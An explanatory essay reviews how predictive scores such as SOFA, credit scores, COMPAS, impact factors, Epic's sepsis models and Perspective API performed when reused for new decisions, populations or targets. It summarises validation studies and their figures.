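Age was a better predictor than SOFA, but using it raised legal concerns. Hermsen and colleagues explain that many states removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. This helps explain the choice of SOFA but doesn't make the score more accurate, and a lottery would have been just as consistent and transparent.

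Specialists have since revised the score as SOFA-2, published in October 2025 and based on data from more than 3 million admissions. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) says that it keeps the original's descriptive purpose. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 64,015 stays at a Boston hospital and found no significant difference in AUC between recorded racial groups. The score ranked patients under 45 well (AUC 0.85) and those 75 or over less well (0.72), and it underpredicted deaths among the oldest. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that crisis plans still rely on SOFA almost everywhere, and uses a simulation to compare eight ways of allocating ventilators, including a lottery.

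### Pricing insurance and screening job applicants by credit history

A credit score summarises someone's borrowing history to predict whether they will repay. In the mid-1990s American insurers began to use scores made from the same records to set premiums, and by 2007 every major car insurer used them. Missed card payments have no obvious connection with car crashes, and Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate.

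The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used a large database of car insurance policies and found that the scores predicted both how many claims customers filed and what the claims cost. They remained strong predictors after the analysts controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, and they also worked within minority groups, so they were not merely a stand-in for race. Using the scores did shift costs between groups, raising the average predicted risk of African Americans by 10% and of Hispanics by 4.2%, and lowering it for non-Hispanic whites and Asians. With the controls in place, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC attributes the difference, about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics, to the scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity.

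Nobody could say why the scores worked. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies objected that without a demonstrated connection, insurers might as well price by hair colour. This is a weak objection about prediction, because the scores do predict claims, and hair colour would be useful to an insurer only if it did too. The objection is stronger on fairness. It also raises doubt about how long the correlation will last, since people who don't know why it holds can't tell when it is about to stop.

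The insurers used credit records to build new scores designed to predict claims rather than repayment. The FTC's result supports those new scores, but it doesn't support using ordinary lending scores for purposes other than lending.

Many American employers check applicants' credit when hiring, usually by buying a version of the credit report that leaves out the score. They usually worry about fraud and theft. People deep in debt may be more tempted to steal, but the evidence for this is thin. In 2012 Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer compared the credit reports of employees at a financial-services company with their later records, and found that the reports predicted neither performance ratings nor dismissals. In the same year Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues found that employees with better credit scores got better performance ratings, but that the scores were not related to misconduct.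 Both studies were small and looked only at people who already had jobs. If employers had turned away the applicants with the worst credit, the studies could have missed a real link.

About ten states have restricted employers' credit checks since 2007, and economists have used the bans as natural experiments. Joshua Ballance, Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but employers also began to ask for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that after the bans Black job-seekers were less likely to find work, and those who found it were more likely to lose it. This suggests that employers made worse matches without credit reports, so credit history probably carries some information about workers, at least where the employer's other information is poor.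 This evidence is still much weaker than the FTC's evidence on insurance claims, and nobody has built and tested a hiring score as insurers did with theirs.

### Sentencing with a score made for supervision

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. The tool rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, mainly from criminal history, and separately lists needs such as housing or addiction treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for statewide use in 2012. The results could also go into the reports that judges read before sentencing.

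The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerns the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. He was rated high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The report to the judge included a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge cited the score anyway, together with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

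Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because the formula was a trade secret that he couldn't check, because the score described a group and not him, and because it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments but put limits on the score. A judge may use it to help

- divert a low-risk offender from prison,
- assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and
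- set the conditions of probation or supervision.

A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must carry written warnings, including that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The European Union's highest court later faced a related question about how heavily lenders rely on credit scores.

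Permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate in practice. Suppose two offenders are both bound for prison, and their cases are alike except that one scores 2 and the other 8. A judge may use the score to help divert the first. The second then goes to prison only because of a higher score, although judges may not use the score to decide who goes to prison. Requiring judges to give independent reasons doesn't solve this, because they can nearly always find some. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight.

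The court also reviewed the evidence on accuracy, but said it was in no position to judge the science. A New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 California study found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. The news organisation ProPublica had just reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe disputed that analysis.

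Greater accuracy would not have settled whether the scores suited sentencing, because a sentence is also supposed to punish in proportion to blame and deter other people, not only prevent the offender's next crime. Wisconsin's own guidance says that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. Those facts may well predict violence, but they don't make the person more blameworthy, and many people would say that youth makes an offender less so.

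The best argument for letting judges see the score is that they will guess at risk with or without it. The court noted that people throughout the justice system make such decisions on intuition or habit. It also cited the American Bar Association's warning that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend when placed among high-risk ones. A moderately accurate score could do good by keeping some low-risk people out of prison, and the court described this use more favorably than any other.

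### Judging researchers by their journals

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor in the early 1960s to help choose journals for the *Science Citation Index*, a database of who cites whom. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. Librarians found it useful for comparing journals. Universities and funders then began using it to compare researchers, reasoning that a paper in a highly cited journal is probably good.

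A journal's impact factor can mislead about individual papers because a few papers collect most of the citations. If a journal's ten papers have 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 36 citations, its impact factor is the average, 5, but nine of the ten papers have fewer than that. If every paper in a second journal has exactly 2 citations, its impact factor is only 2. Yet a paper picked at random from the first journal has more citations than one from the second only three times in ten, the same number twice and fewer five times. Real journals are less extreme, and papers in high-impact journals do tend to get more citations. But when Vincent Larivière and colleagues published the citation distributions for 11 well-known journals in 2016, between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the papers had fewer citations than their journal's impact factor.

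Ludo Waltman and Vincent Traag, who study citation statistics, have argued that this shows only that the impact factor is a poor guide to how often a particular paper is cited, whereas a hiring committee wants to know how good the paper is. Citations are a noisy sign of quality. If a journal's referees are strict, its papers may be similar in quality even though their citation counts differ widely, and the journal's average may then be a better guide to a paper's quality than the paper's own count. In Waltman and Traag's simulations, either measure can be more accurate, depending on how noisy citations are and how well journals select papers. A new paper also has no citations to count. The argument is sound, but it makes the case for using an impact factor depend on how well that journal's referees select papers, which committees seldom check.

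Reformers have focused more on how the impact factor is used than on how it is calculated. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions not to use journal metrics in hiring, promotion or funding. A 2022 European agreement, which led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), commits signatories to abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor. Practice has changed more slowly. Erin McKiernan and colleagues found in 2019 that 40% of research-intensive universities in the United States and Canada mentioned impact factors in their promotion documents, mostly with approval.

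In 2025 Clarivate, which publishes the impact factor, stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers when calculating it. The change makes the impact factor a somewhat better description of journals, but no more suitable for judging individual researchers. France's national research centre, the CNRS, went further and announced that it would drop its subscription to Web of Science, Clarivate's citation database, from January 2026. Committees can still look up a journal's reputation or rely on what they remember of it.

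### What changed in each case

| Score | People or things scored | Outcome of interest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | intensive-care patients → COVID-19 patients needing ventilators | organ failure → death | tracking illness → rationing |
| Credit history in insurance | borrowers → drivers | repayment → claims | lending → setting premiums |
| Credit history in hiring | borrowers → job applicants | repayment → performance and honesty | lending → hiring |
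| COMPAS | offenders in the corrections system → defendants awaiting sentence | reoffending, plus blame and deterrence | supervision and treatment → punishment |
| Impact factor | journals → researchers | citations to a journal → quality of a person's work | selecting journals → hiring and funding |

The number of changes doesn't predict how well a reuse turned out. Insurance and hiring look almost the same in the table, but the insurance use has much stronger support because insurers rebuilt the score to predict claims, which are easy to count, so the FTC could check the result. Job performance is harder to define, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

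Much of the problem with reusing SOFA came from the change in patients. Doctors had already tested the score as a predictor of death, and it ranked ordinary intensive-care patients tolerably well. It predicted death much less well in the new patients, nearly all of whom had the same failing organ. A study of a few hundred patients was enough to show this, but it appeared almost a year after hospitals had written their plans.

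COMPAS differs because the purpose of the decision was one of the things that changed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that the warning about the lack of a Wisconsin study could be removed once someone had done the study. Such a study would not justify removing the warning that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, because no study of reoffending can show how much punishment someone deserves.

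## What happened when predictive models were moved to new places, targets and conditions?

A statistical model can fail even when people use it for the decision it was built to inform. A hospital that adopts it may treat different patients from those in the original data, the quantity it predicts may not be the one its users care about, or the economy may change after the modellers gather their data.

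### New hospitals: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect sepsis before doctors otherwise would. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies many of these hospitals with electronic records, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

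In 2021 a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model. The test covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. An alert helps most when doctors have been slow to act, but the model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

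The definition of sepsis had changed along with the hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, team member Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the score jumps at 12:15, a test that counts the later score credits the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected.

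Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix the model, because it would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, but it implies that the published figures didn't apply to a hospital that switched the model on without tuning it.

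Other hospitals have had results like Michigan's. Another team found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across one network of nine hospitals, and the two lowest were at the hospitals where sepsis was most common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, collected 22 published tests of Epic's models and compared the results with the company's figures.

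| What the Epic model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 (seven studies) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (five studies) |
| Death within a longer period (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 (three studies) |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (three studies) |
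| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (two studies) |

Two of the six models did almost exactly as well as Epic had said. But the deterioration model's average covers a range from 0.63 to 0.85 across sites, so a hospital can't tell from the table how well the model performs there. The readmission model had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.76 among ordinary inpatients, but only 0.51 among patients whom Duke University's doctors were treating with intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

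### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

Epic's new sepsis model performed better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 227,091 visits and admissions at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while Epic had found 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

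The alert threshold did not transfer nearly as well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed well over 40% of its cases. Most alerts were also still false, and staff looking for sepsis within the next 12 hours would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against trusting the scores that early. At Michigan, that excluded 30% of all sepsis cases.

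As with SOFA, some of the high AUCs are due in good part to testing on a mixed group of patients, which is easier to rank. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the new model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of these patients went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, where a doctor is more likely to learn something new from a warning, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also depends on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use to monitor sepsis nationally.

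A hospital that skips the tuning may do worse than any of these, although it's hard to say how much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and calculated its accuracy in two ways. The usual way gives each stay one score. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who didn't develop it, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They also went through the stays hour by hour and checked whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

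The hourly question is closer to the one a nurse faces, because nobody at the bedside knows in advance which eight hours will matter. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later true one. Tuned models had better hourly results (0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' hospitals). Part of that gap may come from tuning and part from differences in the two teams' calculations.

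### New patients with the same diagnosis

Psychiatrists want to predict which patients with schizophrenia will improve on an antipsychotic drug. Researchers usually test models for this on other patients from the same study. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) had the data to test models across studies. They used five international drug trials with the same diagnosis and symptom scale and 1,513 patients in all. For each trial, they trained a model on 217 variables recorded at the start, such as psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks.

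They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 |
| Patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in a fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

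Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 appeared when the models were tested on held-back patients from their own trial. The first figure is too high because a model with 217 variables can fit chance patterns in the patients it was trained on, a problem called *overfitting*. Testing the models on patients from another trial lowered the score by a further 0.06, which was more than half of their 0.10 advantage over guessing in their own trial. Of the 20 pairings of one trial's model with another trial's patients, three did better than chance.

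Chekroud and colleagues suggest several explanations. The trials enrolled different people (one was for teenagers, another for older adults), and the share who reached remission varied from 24% to 47%. Yet the models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials. The data may also have lacked what matters most, such as a patient's social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated its patients. Everyone within a trial gets the same protocol, so a model trained on one trial can't learn how the protocol affects outcomes. Training on four trials at once should have helped with this, but it didn't.

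Only three of the five models beat chance even in their own trial, so part of the problem was that the models barely worked to begin with. Chekroud, interviewed for PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which do not prove that a drug works.

### A new target: from cost to need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to pick the patients. One of the most widely used algorithms predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems used it to decide who needed care most.

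In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's risk scores, along with medical records and insurance claims, for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

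As a forecast of cost, the algorithm treated Black and white patients about equally. The problem was that Black patients' costs were on par with those of healthier white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

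Spending depends on how ill people are, but also on how easily they can get treatment. As a rough illustration, White patients across the whole sample averaged 1.20 active chronic illnesses and cost $7,540 a year, or about $6,300 per illness. Black patients averaged 1.90 and cost $8,442, or about $4,400 per illness. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost and the same priority. The algorithm correctly learned how past records related to spending, and a more accurate cost forecast would have had the same flaw.

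Cost was not a silly choice. Sicker people do cost more on average, and insurers already record every dollar, whereas no database has a column for need. A health system that ran the programme purely to save money might even prefer a forecast of cost. But the stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. (Even need is a proxy here. The programme ought to go to those who will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems simply assume these are the people with the greatest needs.)

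The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Removing the disparity this way would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Readers often mistake this increase for the effect of predicting health instead of cost.

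Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect. The team trained new models on the hospital's data and tested them on held-out records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The team then worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

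### New conditions: the Gaussian copula

Banks in the late 1990s had reasonable ways to estimate whether one company would default on its debts. They had much more trouble estimating how likely two or more companies were to default together, because large companies default so rarely that there was little history to learn from.

In *On Default Correlation: A Copula Function Approach* (2000), David Li, a statistician with actuarial training, proposed a way to model how companies' defaults are related. Li borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that actuaries use to study how long people live, and treated a company's default as its death. Actuaries already had methods for married couples, whose deaths are related because losing a spouse raises the risk of dying. Li first used market prices for each company's debt to estimate its chance of surviving to a given date. Li then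 joined the companies' survival curves with a *copula*, a function that combines individual probabilities into a joint one, choosing the Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell curve.

If companies A and B have probabilities p_A and p_B of defaulting within a year, then

P(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p_A), Φ⁻¹(p_B); ρ)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the point on the standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left. For a probability of 5%, the point is −1.645. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ both fall below their points. Only ρ describes how the companies' fates are linked.

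Suppose each company has a 5% chance of defaulting:

| Correlation ρ | Both default | At least one defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% | 9.29% |
| 0.6 | 1.55% | 8.45% |
| 0.9 | 3.19% | 6.81% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Suppose a bank pools the two companies' loans and sells the pool in two slices. Investors in the junior slice take the loss from the first default, and investors in the senior slice lose money only if both companies default. As ρ goes from 0 to 0.6, the senior investors' risk grows about sixfold and the junior investors' risk falls a little, even though neither company is more likely to default. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) worked this way, usually with many more loans and several slices. The value of a senior slice therefore depended heavily on a correlation that nobody could observe directly.

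Li's paper was about corporate debt. Rating agencies used models of the same family for CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities, with assumptions that reflected years when American house prices mostly rose. In such years, a homeowner who can't pay can usually sell, and defaults mostly come from private misfortunes such as illness or divorce, which don't happen to everyone at once. When house prices fell across the country, millions of homeowners simultaneously lost the option of selling to avoid default. Senior slices with the highest ratings lost much of their value.

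The journalist Felix Salmon told the popular version of this story in a 2009 *Wired* article, *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula That Killed Wall Street*. In his account, bankers eagerly adopted Li's formula because it reduced a very hard problem to a single number, and they ignored warnings about its limits until it ruined them.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears examined that story in two papers published in 2014, drawing on 114 interviews with people who worked in the markets. They found that many modellers at investment banks knew the formula's weaknesses well and disliked it. To match market prices, traders needed a different correlation for each slice of the same pool, which would make no sense if the model were right. The banks kept it anyway because traders at different firms could use it to talk about prices, and because accountants accepted its valuations, which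 let a bank record the profit on a long-term deal straight away.

MacKenzie and Spears are probably right that the bankers were not simply fooled. People interviewed after a crash have an obvious reason to say that they never trusted the model, but some of the doubts were recorded beforehand. Paul Embrechts and two colleagues circulated a paper in 1999 on the dangers of relying on correlation to describe extreme losses, and Li warned in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2005 against believing everything that came out of the model. This makes the case more worrying, because a bank still used the model to value its deals even though its own experts distrusted it.

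The formula was also not the only source of error in the calculations. If the correlation in the example stays at 0.3 but each borrower's chance of defaulting rises from 5% to 20%, as it might when house prices fall, the chance that both default rises from 0.71% to 6.6%. At the old default rate, even a perfect correlation would have produced only 5%. A rating based on default rates from the boom would have been far too optimistic with any copula.

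### How often do transferred models fail?

Cases like these don't show how often models fail, because researchers and journals tend to choose cases that went wrong. A hospital that checks a model and finds that it works has little reason to publish the result. Suppose 100 hospitals adopt a model, and it fails at 20 of them. If half of the failures and a tenth of the successes are published, readers will see ten failures and eight successes, and will think the model usually fails.

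Published studies can also make models look better than they are. Developers like to publish good results, and a hospital may switch off a bad model without telling anyone. Patel and colleagues searched systematically, which protects against picking only the famous failures, but they could include only what journals had published. The 22 studies they included cover 34 sites, whereas hundreds of hospitals use Epic's models. The sites that publish are often university hospitals, and Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model did worse there than at hospitals with less complicated patients.

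The schizophrenia study is less open to this objection, since Chekroud and colleagues registered their design in 2016, before they had results, and reported all 20 pairings. Across those five trials, failure was the usual outcome. But the trials covered one illness and one class of drugs, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model for sepsis or credit would still work in a new setting. Estimating that would require a list of transferred models drawn up before anyone knew how they had performed, including models nobody has thought to test.

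## How did a comment-moderation tool become the standard measure of toxicity?

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective API to help websites moderate comments. It scores how toxic a piece of text is, and other programs can query it through an application programming interface (API). In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tried to list its uses. They found 241 papers that use or study it, and most of them have nothing to do with moderating comments.

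### A score for moderators

Perspective grew out of Jigsaw's research with Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and opened to the public in 2017. That June, *The New York Times* announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, according to the news site OODA Loop. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

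A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, so moderators can read the highest-scoring comments first. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The model learned from more than a million comments that people had rated.

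The score is supposed to be the probability that a comment is toxic, so a comment at 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one at 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On such a dataset, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity, but the chance is much lower where toxicity is rare. In a forum where 1 comment in 100 is toxic, it is about 2% (odds of 7/3 × 1/99, or about 0.024), if the comments are otherwise like those in the dataset. This is acceptable for moderators sorting a queue, because they only need the ranking to be right.

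Perspective scores a text without information about its author, its recipient, or the message it replies to. An insult between friends therefore gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. This matters less to a moderator, who can read the thread.

The definition also has problems. The published version requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it was either. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away, citing a field experiment in which hiding toxic posts made people spend less time on social media. The experiment only partly supports their doubt, because someone can leave one discussion in disgust and stay on the site for hours. Still, it suggests that the same comment repels some readers and attracts others.

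### What researchers used it for

Of the 241 papers, 18 are critiques. Hartmann and colleagues sorted the other 223 by how they used Perspective:

- 83 treated it as a baseline, a system to compare with other detectors of toxic or hateful text.
- 61 used it to evaluate language models.
- 50 used it to study online discourse.
- 29 used it to filter the text on which language models train.

So 140 papers relied on the scores to measure or filter something else. The counts are approximate, because one author sorted the papers by hand and a language model's labels for the type of use matched the author's only 80% of the time.

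The review also describes how well the score matched what researchers wanted to measure, though it gives no counts. Some researchers studied toxic language and used the toxicity score, much as Jigsaw intended. Others studied hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, and used the narrower identity-attack score, usually admitting that it was only a proxy. In the worst cases, researchers set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, then reported toxicity scores without telling readers that they had measured something different.

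### Incivility in Congress and on television

In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used Perspective, which they called a "validated" classifier, to score all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. They found that incivility rose 23% over a decade. In *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022), the Los Angeles Times quoted the team calling the result "the first robust evidence" of such a rise.

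Hartmann and colleagues cite this study and *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) as examples of an unstated change of construct. The criticism applies less well to the second study, which defines incivility as covering insults, personal attacks and racist or sexist terms, and gives Jigsaw's definition of toxicity nearby, so an attentive reader can see that the two differ.

In 2025 Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best *F1* at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines two quantities: *precision*, the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, and *recall*, the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flags. The formula is

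F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a perfect classifier scores 1. Suppose 60 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil, and the tool flags 120 tweets, of which 30 are uncivil. Precision is 30/120 = 0.25, recall is 30/60 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.33.

A tool this inaccurate can't identify which tweets are uncivil, but it might still detect a trend. If the number of uncivil tweets in the example doubled from 60 to 120 and the tool's error rates stayed the same, the number it flagged would rise from 120 to about 144. The tool would understate the change but get the direction right. However, 24 extra false alarms would produce the same increase. These could occur if politicians began to talk more about groups whose names raise the score. Human coding of a few thousand tweets from each end of the decade would help to distinguish a rise in incivility from a rise in false alarms.

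*Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020) found that people who admitted to uncivil political talk online also tended to write posts that Perspective scored as uncivil. Two of the four authors worked at Jigsaw. The result gives some support for using the scores to compare social media users, whose writing resembles the comments in the training data.

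Television news is even less like the online comments Perspective was built to moderate. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, used 51 transcripts from February 2019 of *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. Two people rated each of 219 snippets, about 200 words long, on scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The raters found PBS the most civil and Fox the least, with MSNBC in between. Perspective also ranked Fox last but wrongly ranked MSNBC above PBS. Its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings for snippets and 0.29 for whole transcripts.

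Perspective missed MSNBC's sarcasm. One snippet that the raters put at 7.5 out of 10 for incivility got a toxicity score of 0.12. It also gave higher scores to neutral reporting that contained words such as "Black", "gay" or "Muslim". (Another possible cause is that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention. If the limit already applied in this study, the tool saw less than half of each snippet.)

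The test also shows why the tool's success at moderation didn't extend to rating whole programmes. Only one of the civil or borderline snippets scored above 0.5, so a moderator who looked only at high scores would have had few false alarms. But a programme's average depends on all its scores, and the differences between the civil snippets' scores were mostly noise.

### Grading language models with a changing tool

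*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) brought Perspective into the evaluation of language models. Its prompts are the first parts of 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each of four ranges of Perspective score. Usually, a language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, Perspective scores them, and researchers report the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

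Developers quickly adopted the test. *GLaM* (2021) used it to evaluate the large language model of the same name. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University that ranks many models, also used it. Once the leading benchmarks included Perspective, anyone who wanted comparable results had a reason to use it.

Jigsaw kept retraining the model behind Perspective and said it could not tell users about every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by resubmitting the same prompts. Perspective had labelled 21,744 of them toxic in 2020, but labelled 11,676 toxic in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a fall of 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the correct figure from these counts is 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and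 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the changes in Perspective's scores were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and that for a question about developing an "IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. Moderators would have welcomed these corrections, but for researchers they meant that a newer language model could look less toxic than an older one only because a newer version of Perspective had scored it.

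This had already happened in HELM, which was about six months old and kept the score each model received when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, 13 got a different toxicity result and 24 changed rank. The models were so closely bunched that OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when the share of its outputs labelled toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone who used HELM to choose one of them would probably still have chosen well.

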